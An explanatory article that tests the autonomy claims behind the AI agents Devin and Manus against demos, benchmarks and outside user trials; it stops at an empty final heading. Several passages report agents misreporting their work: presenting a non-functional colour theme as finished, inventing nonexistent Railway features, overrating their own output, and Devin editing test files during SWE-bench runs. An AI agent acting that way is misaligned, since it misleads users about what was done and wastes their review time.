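# Testing the autonomy claims of agent startups: Devin, Manus and similar launches

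## What Cognition and Manus said their agents could do

Devin and Manus are commercial AI agents, systems that take a goal from a user and carry out many steps towards it with tools such as a web browser, a command line and a code editor. Cognition, a startup in San Francisco, announced Devin in March 2024 as a software engineer. Butterfly Effect, a startup that developed in Wuhan, launched Manus a year later as an agent for almost any sort of research and office work. Both companies made an autonomy claim, which is a claim that an agent completes a kind of work from start to finish without human help. Few people outside the companies could use either product when the claims first spread. When outsiders got access, many of their trials went badly.

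An agent differs from a chatbot mostly in the software around the language model. A chatbot asked to compare flats for rent returns text, and the person still has to open the listings and do the sums. In an agent, the model's output is an action, such as opening a page or running a program. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action, until the model produces a final answer. Both products can use the same model, but nobody has to read the agent's intermediate results, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

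A coding assistant falls somewhere between the two. It also writes code, but a programmer reads each suggestion and decides what comes next. In a March 2025 discussion on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, the AI engineer and conference organiser Shawn Wang likened such tools to "lane assist" in a car. Wang said people who build agents generally thought these lower levels of autonomy had done better so far. Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, was then worth $10 billion, while the people behind Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two early attempts at agents that run alone, had moved on to other things. Wang also thought that better models were changing this month by month. Cognition and Butterfly Effect were both betting on high autonomy, where others had failed.

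### What an autonomy claim contains

"Autonomous" sounds like a single property that a product either has or lacks. An autonomy claim is really a bundle of four statements, and any one of them can be true while the others are false:

- **Which tasks the agent finishes.** A demonstration can settle this for the task on the screen, and for very little else.
- **How often it finishes them.** This takes many attempts, with the failures counted.
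- **How much human time each task takes.** Writing the instructions, answering questions, checking the result and repairing it all belong in the total.
- **Whether the agent notices when it is stuck.** One agent stops and asks. Another carries on for hours, or hands over broken work as finished.

The time an agent saves depends on how often it succeeds, how long people spend briefing it and checking its work, and whether it reports its failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job takes a programmer 120 minutes, that briefing an agent takes 15 minutes and checking its work 30, and that the programmer does the job by hand whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, the average job takes 45 + 0.5 × 120 = 105 minutes of human time, a modest saving. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the average is 45 + 0.7 × 120 = 129 minutes, which is longer than doing the job without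 the agent. If it still succeeds 30% of the time but reports every failure, nobody spends time checking bad work, and the average falls to 15 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 120 = 108 minutes. An agent that fails at most of its jobs can therefore still save time if it reports its failures, so a buyer can't judge an agent by its success rate alone.

### Devin, March 2024

On 12 March 2024 Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". The title implies more than writing code, since engineers also work out what a vague request means and answer for the result. In the launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu (2024), called Devin a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could either build alongside an engineer or "independently complete tasks for you to review". Building alongside an engineer resembles the work of a coding assistant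 with more freedom to act, so only the second mode is autonomous in the sense that made the launch famous, and even then a person reviews the finished work.

Devin has its own command line, code editor and browser inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can install and run programs without affecting the user's machine. A user sets a task by chat. Devin plans and carries out the work, reporting progress in real time, and the user can give feedback or settle a design choice along the way. Users no longer have to start each task by chat. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) describes automations that a team can set up to start work when an event occurs in Slack, GitHub or another system.

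Wu supported the title with a list of examples, most of them small and concrete. He said Devin had read a blog post and run an image-generation tool to make pictures with hidden messages. It had built and put online a website that simulates the Game of Life, a mathematical toy in which patterns of cells evolve on a grid. It had fixed bugs in an open-source book on competitive programming and, given only a link to a research repository, set up fine-tuning (further training on new data) for a language model. In sympy, a Python library for algebra, it had reproduced a bug in how logarithms are handled, then written and tested a fix. Wu also said Devin had done real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and outsiders soon set out to check that claim.

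These examples vary considerably in how much direction a person gave Devin. For the Game of Life site, a user asked for features one after another and Devin added them. For a reported issue in an open-source project, Wu wrote that a link was enough and that Devin did all the setup and context gathering. Both count as finishing a task "end to end", but a buyer could not have worked out from the list how much time an engineer would have to spend with Devin.

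The post gave even less detail on the other parts of the claim. The only success rate it reported was on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, where Devin resolved 13.86% of issues. That was far above earlier systems, but Devin still failed on about six issues in seven. Wu gave no figures for human time, and addressed getting stuck only with a general assurance that Devin could "learn over time, and fix mistakes".

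That assurance mattered because Wu also wrote that Devin could carry out engineering tasks requiring "thousands of decisions". Suppose an agent gets each decision right 99.9% of the time, any uncorrected error ruins the task, and the agent never corrects one. It would get through a thousand decisions about 37% of the time. At 99% per decision, it would almost never do so. Real errors are often harmless, and tests catch some of the others, so this calculation overstates the difficulty. But it shows why long tasks depend on the agent finding and fixing its own mistakes, an ability that a short list of successes doesn't test.

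Cognition kept Devin in early access while it added capacity, and engineers who wanted to try it had to join a waitlist or write to the company. Cognition had by then raised $21 million in a round led by the venture firm Founders Fund.

### Manus, March 2025

Butterfly Effect already had a successful product, Monica, when it launched Manus. Monica is a browser extension that brings together several companies' language models. According to ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025), the founder, Xiao Hong, aimed Monica at customers outside China, turned down a $30 million offer from ByteDance in early 2024 and raised money late that year at a valuation of nearly $100 million. Xiao said he had little interest in training large models, and the company's business was to build good products on top of other companies' models.

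Manus launched on 6 March 2025 with a video in English. In it, the co-founder and chief scientist, Yichao Ji, made a broader claim than Cognition had, calling Manus "a truly autonomous agent that bridges the gap between conception and execution" rather than "just another chatbot or workflow". Ji said other AI stopped at generating ideas, while Manus "delivers results". KrASIA's *The next DeepSeek?* has the fullest transcript, in which Ji also calls the product "potentially a glimpse into AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level abilities in every area. The company also said Manus had beaten OpenAI's models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants.

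Manus showed its agent screening résumés, researching property and analysing stocks. These tasks are harder to check than Devin's, where a repaired program either passes its tests or fails them. A ranking of job applicants can look thorough and still put the wrong person first, and the user may never find out. It is therefore harder to measure how often a general agent completes its wider range of tasks properly.

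Technically, Manus works much like Devin. Rüdiger Berlich (2025), in *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search, Ubuntu sandbox*, found that each task ran in its own sandbox under Ubuntu, a version of Linux, where Manus wrote code, installed the software it needed and tested it. Users could watch through a browser window that showed the files in VS Code, a widely used code editor, but allowed little interaction. To intervene, they sent another message, and Manus refined the result in the same sandbox.

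*China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025) quotes another early user, the company founder Yong Qian, who said that Manus makes a list of tasks, works through them one at a time, fixes the problems it meets and "asks questions if it needs new commands". Asking questions is better than getting stuck, but it requires somebody to be there to answer, which the phrase "truly autonomous" leaves out.

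In the video Ji mentioned only "several distinct models", but a few days later he confirmed on X that Manus ran on Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and on fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Butterfly Effect published no detailed technical paper. Some critics concluded that Manus was just a wrapper around other companies' work. On ChinaTalk, the policy analyst Dean Ball recalled that enthusiasm for Devin had collapsed in the same way, once people took it to be OpenAI's GPT-4 with prompts and supporting software around it. This criticism doesn't refute the autonomy claim, because if the agent finishes the work, it hardly matters to the customer who trained the model. But relying on other companies' models does affect how long a test result stays valid, since the agent can improve sharply or get worse whenever its maker swaps in a new model.

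Access to Manus was even scarcer than access to Devin had been. Users needed an invitation code, and *China's AI agent Manus gains traction amid growing demand for autonomous AI* (Jing, 2025) reports that resellers soon offered codes for as much as 100,000 yuan, about $13,900. It is doubtful that anyone paid that much. The company denied selling codes through any official channel. Zhang Tao, a partner at the company, attributed the scarcity to limited server capacity and said there had never been a marketing budget. In the first days, under 1% of people on the waitlist had received a code, according to OODA Loop's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus*. The waitlist eventually reached 3.5 million people, according to RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*, before the company opened access in May 2025.

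Manus still won praise quickly. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, commended it, as did Victor Mustar, who leads product at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Ball, who had no stake in the product, borrowed an account and asked Manus to book a train ticket on Amtrak's website. It succeeded on the first attempt, whereas OpenAI's rival agent, Operator, had kept failing. One booking shows that Manus could complete the task but provides almost no evidence of how often it would. The company had also given early access codes to chosen influencers, which made Wang "somewhat suspicious" of the breathless posts that followed. Other early users told Rai and colleagues that Manus made factual errors and crashed partway through tasks.

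### The two companies in late 2026

Both companies have prospered. Dina (2026) reports in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* that investors valued Cognition at $26 billion in May 2026 and $48 billion in September. On 3 December Cognition (2026) announced a further round of more than $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. Its run-rate revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $492 million in May to over $1.4 billion. Cognition also claims more for its agents than it did before. It now offers "Devin Bots" that it says look after a whole area of a customer's software as an engineering team would.

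The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in Manus in April 2025 at a valuation of about $500 million, and within months Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China, according to 宋's *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (2026). Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025, for more than $2 billion according to press reports cited by Fortune (2025). In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and Manus has been independent again since 1 September (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). In October its parent raised over $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. 凤凰网's *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人* (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue at $400 million to $500 million at the end of June.

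## Demonstration videos and benchmark scores

One of Cognition's launch videos showed Devin working on a job from Upwork. Outsiders could check it closely because they knew what the client had asked for and could read the code Devin started from.

### The Upwork video

The client wanted to use a rented server to run existing computer-vision models that detect road damage. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the advertisement as asking for "detailed instructions" for doing this on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. Cognition gave Devin only the advertisement's opening sentence, about making inferences with the models in the repository, and told it to "figure it out". Devin therefore never received the request for instructions.

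In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video and then did the client's job himself. He noticed that Devin was fixing errors in files that weren't in the client's repository and that Devin had apparently created itself. The repository's README, the file that explains how to use a project, already contained the necessary steps, and they still worked after a one-line change. Devin seemed to have missed them and wrote unnecessary code, including a clumsy file-reading routine where Python's standard library would have worked. The job took Brown about half an hour, while the timestamps in Devin's chat window ran over many hours and into the next day.

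The comparison of times is rough, because Brown was writing instructions while Devin was writing code, and a chat timestamp can't show whether the agent was working or waiting for a reply. The other findings are firmer, since anyone could look for the files and read the README. The machine-learning engineer Devansh also noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, which suggests that Cognition searched for a suitable job. As 80 Level remarked, companies often choose favourable examples for promotional material.

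Brown's harshest criticism concerned Cognition's description of the video, which invited viewers to watch Devin get paid for doing work. The video shows neither a payment nor a client accepting the work. In *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann quotes Brown calling the claim "just a lie" but what Devin did on screen "kind of impressive". A payment would have been the best evidence in the video, because it would have shown that a stranger with no stake in Cognition had accepted the work. Instead, the video shows Devin making progress on a task that Cognition had rewritten. Devin may have completed other Upwork jobs, as Wu said at the launch, but this video doesn't show a completed one.

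Many people believed the description. Even *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), a largely critical account from the research lab Answer.AI, said the video showed Devin "independently completing an Upwork bounty". Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann reports a reply from Cognition.

Some programmers defended Devin by arguing that an agent that spends a day on an hour's work can still be worth using if it costs far less to run than an engineer's time. That is a fair point about the hours the agent works unattended, but somebody still has to check the result, and needless code makes checking take longer. This client would have had a lot of code to review and still no instructions.

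### Devin's score on SWE-bench

Cognition documented its SWE-bench result far better than its video. Each problem in the benchmark pairs an issue from a Python project with the change that resolved it, including at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The agent gets the issue and the code but not the new tests. It succeeds if all the specified tests pass on its version of the code.

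Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a fairly careful procedure. Devin worked from a standard prompt, without further human input, for at most 45 minutes per issue. Cognition installed the Python environment beforehand and removed later versions of the code so that Devin couldn't look up the answer. It also restored any test files that Devin had altered. Devin attempted 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark, and resolved 79 of them (13.86%). The 95% confidence interval for a sample of that size is about 11% to 17%. Cognition published Devin's code edits and the software for testing them, so outsiders could check the score.

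The choice of baselines favored Devin more than the procedure did. Cognition compared Devin's 13.86% with 1.96% for the best earlier unassisted system and 4.80% for the best assisted one, which was told which files to edit. Both baseline scores came from Claude 2, a 2023 model used as a plain language model, which had to write its change without running any code. Devin could run the program, read the errors and try again, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Devin copied a faulty suggestion from the bug report, saw the tests fail and corrected it. The comparison is good evidence that agents do better than plain models at this work, but it does little to show that Cognition had built an unusually good agent.

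In early April 2024, three weeks after Devin's launch, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, an open-source agent that used GPT-4. It resolved about 12% of the issues in the full SWE-bench benchmark, which is within the margin of error of Devin's score.

The score supports a narrow claim of autonomy, that Devin could take a written issue in a well-tested Python project, find the right files and fix the problem without help about one time in seven. Many of the successful edits changed a single line. In one failure, Devin was asked to add an option to every dataset loader in scikit-learn, but it changed several and missed two. In another, from sympy, it edited the wrong class and handled one of four comparison operators.

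"Software engineer" suggests someone colleagues can rely on to finish a task. At one success in seven, they would have to find the good patch among six bad ones, and in ordinary work they would have no hidden tests to identify it. If a job again takes a programmer 120 minutes by hand, and writing the brief takes no time, Devin's attempts would save an average of 0.1386 × 120, or about 17 minutes per job, before checking. The team would save time overall only if checking each attempt took less than that. SWE-bench also doesn't test whether an agent can find out what a client wants, which Devin failed to do in the Upwork demonstration.

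Passing the tests is also an imperfect measure of whether the problem was solved. In a second experiment, Cognition let Devin see the final tests, and its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100. Some of that gain came from easier debugging. But one newly solved issue, from the web framework Django, had a test that required the exact wording of an error message, which no engineer could have guessed from the issue. Cognition called this a fault in the benchmark, and acknowledged that the models behind Devin and its rivals had all been trained on data from these popular repositories.

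In February 2026, the same two faults led OpenAI to give up SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems it had asked programmers to screen in 2024. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark (September 2026), OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

### Manus and GAIA

Butterfly Effect based its claim to have beaten OpenAI on the GAIA benchmark. GAIA's questions have short answers that a program can mark, but finding an answer may take several steps of browsing, reading files and calculating. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. Butterfly Effect ran its own tests of Manus and compared the results with the scores that OpenAI had published a month earlier for Deep Research, its agent for writing research reports.

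| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| 3 (hardest) | 57.7% | 47.6% |

Manus led at every level, though at level 2 the two were practically tied. Its lead at level 3 was ten points, but GAIA's public question set has only 26 questions at that level, and Manus's score of 57.7% matches 15 correct answers out of 26. If Butterfly Effect used that set, the lead amounts to fewer than three questions. The answers to the public set are also available online, so when an agent scores high on it, someone needs to check that the agent didn't find them there.

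Even if Manus had a secure lead on GAIA, an employer would learn little from it about how well Manus screens résumés, because GAIA tests whether an agent can find the one correct answer to a factual question.

A misleading video also circulated about Manus, though in this case the company wasn't to blame. The widely shared clip appeared to show the agent operating several smartphone apps, but Ji confirmed that the program in it wasn't Manus.

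### The Remote Labor Index

The Upwork video did not show whether a client would accept an agent's work. In October 2025, researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published a benchmark to test this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects range from 3D product models and architectural plans to animated advertisements and data analysis.

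An agent gets a project's brief and files, works alone and submits a result. Human evaluators compare it with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Manus ranked first among the six agents in the original test, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. That is only one more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, so the ranking among the leaders means little. It is much clearer that all the agents scored low, since even the top of the 95% interval for Manus is only about 5%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sorts the agents' failures into overlapping groups. Of these failures, 45.6% involved poor quality, 35.7% involved missing or truncated work, and 17.6% involved technical faults such as corrupt or empty files.

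Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but this figure can't show how consistently they judge the few borderline projects that decide an agent's score. Almost all projects fail, so two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of them at random would still agree about 95% of the time.

Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the benchmark favoured multimedia projects because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the results in a web viewer. The successes in the early tests were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, and the last two are close to what Manus had advertised. Manus's 2.5% score is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would have succeeded at researching property or analysing stocks. The score is still strong evidence against the broader claim that Manus was a "truly autonomous agent" that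 "delivers results", because clients pay for all of these kinds of work.

Brand and Burnham also suspect that the first round understated what some of the models could do. In the two test environments the researchers built themselves, models had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Manus ran as a finished product with its own environment, which may have helped it finish first.

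Scores have since risen quickly, as the results from Mazeika and colleagues, Brand and Burnham, and Scale Labs show:

| Date | Best agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. In Scale Labs' October ranking, GPT-6 Astra was one project behind Opus 5.5. Manus's results had barely changed, with version 1.6 Max, its newest in the July ranking, completing seven projects.

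Better models account for only part of the rise, because the test conditions also became more generous. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July results, each model had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The original budget was $30. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. The Center added this step because agents tended to overrate their own work.

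An architecture project shows how that optimism can mislead a client. The project required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. When the Center tried using an AI judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the humans. A company that relies on one AI agent to check another could overestimate the second agent's success rate almost threefold.

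The newest models still fall short on other office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

In programming, by contrast, models now pass nearly every test of the kind that Devin mostly failed in 2024. Scale Labs reports scores of about 99% for the leading models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Cognition now argues that such tests are too lenient, and in June 2026 it introduced FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change.

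*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the new standard. Tests can pass wrong code because they miss errors, or fail correct code because they are too specific. They also can't detect changes that work but a maintainer would refuse, for example because they ignore the project's conventions or alter code unrelated to the request. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which high-scoring models often produced such changes.

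Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks for FrontierCode, spending more than 40 hours on each. They decided which faults would make them reject a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for qualities such as good tests, readable style and keeping to the task. The code in the Upwork video would probably have scored badly even where it ran correctly, because so much of it was unnecessary.

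The best model on FrontierCode in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition has an interest in how coding agents are measured because it sells them, but it chose a far stricter standard than the one it had used to launch Devin. FrontierCode scores are still only predictions of maintainers' decisions, which merge rates in real projects record directly. Cognition released version 2.0 in October. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%.

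## Trials by outside users

Cognition opened Devin to paying customers in December 2024, at $500 a month for an engineering team. Engineers could now give it their own tasks instead of watching it do tasks the company had picked, and within weeks some had published their results.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI used Devin for a month and published their findings on 8 January 2025. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* lists all 20 tasks they set, with a grade and a comment for each. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the team called the other three inconclusive.

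| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

A team member first asked Devin to copy data from Notion, a notes and database service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation for both services and guided the user, menu by menu, through creating the credentials it needed. About an hour later, it sent a link to a correctly filled spreadsheet. The code was wordy, but the job took only a few minutes of human attention. Devin also succeeded when Whitaker asked it for a program that tracks the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn, giving all the instructions from a phone.

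Another task was impossible. Someone on the team wanted to run several applications in a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, so that they could share a database. Railway doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying different approaches and invented Railway features that don't exist. The team graded the task inconclusive because the request was at fault. That is fair as a judgement of Devin's coding, but the task is among the most useful of the 20 as a test of autonomy. The user didn't know that the plan couldn't work, and an engineer who reported this after an hour would have done the job well.

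In the third case, Devin was asked to add a feature to an app that would compare a user's input with values from earlier runs and alert the user if they differed. A team member spent several hours trying to get Devin's version to work, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. If "several" means three, the job took about four and a half hours in total, three times as long as it would have without Devin. Tangermann concluded from the trial that Devin took far longer than any human coder, but this is the only task for which the team says how long the work took without Devin, so the evidence for such a general claim is thin.

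One of the team's two main complaints was that they couldn't tell in advance which tasks would succeed, since jobs that resembled the early successes went on to fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job takes 120 minutes by hand, and that briefing Devin and checking its work take 45 minutes. At three successes in 20, a team makes nearly seven attempts for each success, so it spends 300 minutes to save 120 minutes of work by hand. If it could pick out the three good tasks beforehand, it would spend 45 minutes on each and save 75, and the same agent would be worth having.

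They also complained about the time they spent rescuing failed attempts. Flath described being excited that Devin's work was nearly right, then changing so much of it that starting from scratch would have been better. An obvious failure wastes less time because nobody tries to repair it. Some failures also took a while to notice. Devin once delivered a web page colour theme that looked finished, and only when a team member tried to modify it did they find that the theme did nothing and the page was showing its default colours.

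Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that "I may as well do them myself". The team went back to tools such as Cursor, where a programmer directs each step and can correct mistakes early.

Tangermann's article on the trial includes no comment from Cognition. In May 2025, Cognition addressed the problem of predicting whether Devin will complete a task by releasing a version that rates its confidence as green, yellow or red.

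### How much weight 20 tasks can bear

Three successes in Answer.AI's 20 tasks is a rate of 15%, but a rate from so few tasks is very uncertain. The usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for samples this small, and here it gives a range of about −1% to 31%, which includes impossible negative rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends alternatives for small samples, including the Wilson score interval, which contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. Here it runs from about 5% to 36%. In the tests of yes-or-no results in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals contained the true rate about 96% of the time with samples of 15 and 30, while ordinary t-intervals contained it only 72% and 84% of the time, respectively.

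Devin's launch score on SWE-bench, 13.86%, is well within that range, so the trial doesn't show that Devin did worse on real work than on Cognition's own test. The tasks differ too much for this agreement to mean much, but readers who relied on the score rather than the title "AI software engineer" had little reason to expect a better result.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It would apply strictly only if the team had picked the 20 tasks at random from a larger body of work, but they chose what to try. At least six of the failures involved FastHTML, a web framework, or nbdev, a system for writing software in notebooks. Answer.AI relies on both, but they are uncommon elsewhere, so the models behind Devin had probably seen little code that used them. Without those six tasks, Devin's record is still only 3 out of 14. Husain also reported that Devin had received plenty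 of documentation and examples, and that Cursor had caused no such trouble. However, a programmer was guiding Cursor, and no other autonomous agent attempted the list, so the trial can't separate Devin's faults from those of agents in general at the end of 2024.

The testers also graded their own tasks, though their comments suggest no consistent bias against Devin. They counted research on building a chatbot as a success even though the sample code was partly wrong, because they had only wanted the general idea. They called a debugging task inconclusive although Devin never suggested looking in the right place. A stricter grader might have counted two successes, while a lenient one who passed all three inconclusive tasks would have counted six, or 30%, which is still far short of an engineer who can work unsupervised.

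All three successes in the team's table were among the 11 tasks that started something new or asked for research; the other nine tasks involved existing code. The team saw no pattern in which tasks worked, and this apparent one could be due to chance. If three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, all of them would have landed in that group of 11 about 14% of the time. The pattern is plausible, but 20 tasks are too few to establish it.

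Answer.AI's results show how small trials can mislead. Its first two tasks both succeeded, so a review written then would have reported a perfect record. Only one of the next 18 tasks succeeded.

### Other engineers who paid for Devin

An engineer at Liquid AI, a company that develops AI models, subscribed to Devin on the first day and had much the same experience. *Testing Devin*, posted on 25 December 2024, covers ten tasks on the company's chat application, from deployment to the user interface. Only one fully succeeded. It was the simplest of the ten, a stand-in for the database connection to use in tests, and the engineer merged it unchanged. On another task Devin produced a decent draft, but the engineer thought of a better design halfway through and finished the work alone because explaining it was too much trouble. The other eight attempts failed even after rounds of correction. The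 bill came to $212. The one success was a change to an existing application, so Answer.AI's record of none in nine doesn't mean that Devin could never do such work.

Four months later the same engineer was still paying and had taken out a second subscription for personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) reports that the biggest lesson was to expect Devin to complete "only 30-50% of the work, not 100%". The engineer now split large functions into small ones that Devin could test separately. When a feature could be built in several ways, the engineer started two or three copies of Devin on different approaches and kept the most promising. Devin still failed at routine chores such as adding Storybook, a common tool for developing interface components, to a nearly empty project.

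The post calls autonomy Devin's greatest strength, which seems at odds with the figure of 30–50%. The engineer meant that Devin could work unattended, on its own machine, while its user was away, whereas Cognition had used the word to mean finishing jobs independently. An agent can work unattended yet be poor at finishing jobs independently, and a customer may still gladly pay for it. If an engineer's time costs a hypothetical $100 an hour, a $500 monthly subscription pays for itself once it saves five hours a month. The engineer compared Devin to three to five interns and said the limit was around five because one person can finish only so much incomplete work.

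The two posts also show that results can depend heavily on the user's experience. The engineer said they changed their mind because they had learned how to use Devin, although Cognition may also have improved the product over those months. Answer.AI's team used it for only one month. They might have learned the same habits by the fourth month, but an agent that can do half a job only after its user has practiced for months is not what the launch post described.

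Yijia Shao, who builds and evaluates agents at Stanford, took a more sympathetic view in *Hands-on Experience with Devin*. Shao and an undergraduate who was new to the project used Devin for a month to prepare research software for release. Shao sorted the failures, including Answer.AI's, by cause, but gave no success rate. The causes include poor communication, poor awareness of the current situation, bad planning and ignorance of the working environment's limits. The Railway task fits the last cause. Shao still called Devin "a solid step" and had found no other agent usable across multiple sessions, apart from Shao's own work.

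The best score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, rose from 0.33% in October 2023 to 55% at the start of 2025, and Shao contrasted this with Answer.AI's 3 in 20. The comparison overstates the gap between tests and use, because 55% was the record for any system and Devin's launch score was far lower. Shao more persuasively attributed the gap to people changing their minds while an agent works, whereas a benchmark issue stays fixed. One user of STORM, a research agent that Shao had helped build, complained, "My thoughts evolve as the agent is working". The Liquid AI engineer's abandoned draft fits this explanation, since Devin had done roughly what the engineer first asked.

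Shao concluded that agents should collaborate with their users, and reported that people preferred collaborative agents to fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons on travel planning and 66% on surveys of related research. Shao's group designs collaborative agents, so it had a stake in that result, but Answer.AI had already reached a similar view and gone back to using Cursor.

Cognition has since moved partway towards the Liquid AI engineer's method of running several copies at once, by building an interface for directing several coding agents. Journal du Net's *Test de Devin Desktop (ex Windsurf)* (2026) reviews this interface and finds its promise of autonomy attractive but the competition serious.

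### Manus during its closed beta

The first trials of Manus, in March 2025, were much shorter than these. Testers used an invitation or a borrowed account and tried a handful of tasks. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch was among those who found the results disappointing, according to Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025). TechCrunch asked Manus to order food from a top-rated place nearby, book a flight from New York to Japan according to precise instructions, and reserve a table at a restaurant, and it failed at all three, BGR's *Chinese AI Manus went viral like DeepSeek* reports. Manus also tried to build a game inspired by the Japanese comic *Naruto*, but stopped with an error after half an hour.

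BGR remarked that OpenAI's demonstration of its agent, Operator, had gone far more smoothly. But OpenAI chose what to show, as Cognition had in the Upwork video, so the demonstration is a poor standard for judging an outsider's trial. Dean Ball made a fairer comparison by giving both agents the same train booking. Operator kept failing, while Manus managed the booking up to payment. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters* that he stopped there because he had no reason to trust the company with his card details, so nobody knows whether Manus would have bought the ticket. He also saw Manus lose track of one task and get caught in a loop on another.

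Ball acknowledged that he tried only two tasks of his own, but others had also ranked Manus above Operator. Shawn Wang said in ChinaTalk's *Manus a DeepSeek Moment* that members of Latent Space, a community of AI engineers, had run the two agents side by side and that Manus "consistently came out on top". He did not say how many tests they ran. These reports are compatible with the failures TechCrunch found, since Manus could beat Operator and still be unreliable. Ball called Manus the best agent of its kind he had used, but added that he had never seen one he would call good.

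Agents at least tended to finish research tasks. A writer for UNU, the United Nations University, asked Manus for a critical analysis of Llama 4, a language model that Meta had just released, and came back from coffee about fifteen minutes later to a detailed report. Research is easier to finish than a flight booking, which one wrong entry can stop, but it is harder to check because a report with a wrong paragraph still looks complete. Ball still said he would choose OpenAI's Deep Research over Manus "any day" for the research it was designed to do.

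Butterfly Effect told TechCrunch in reply that the main purpose of the closed beta was to "stress-test various parts of the system and identify issues". BGR dismissed this as a predictable excuse. It is a reasonable answer to crashes, particularly as the company was short of servers and Ball suspected that a lack of computing power caused some of the glitches. It is a weaker answer to a failed restaurant booking, because Ji had said publicly days earlier that Manus "delivers results". If the beta was to blame, the faults should have become rare once Manus was a finished product.

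### Manus a year later

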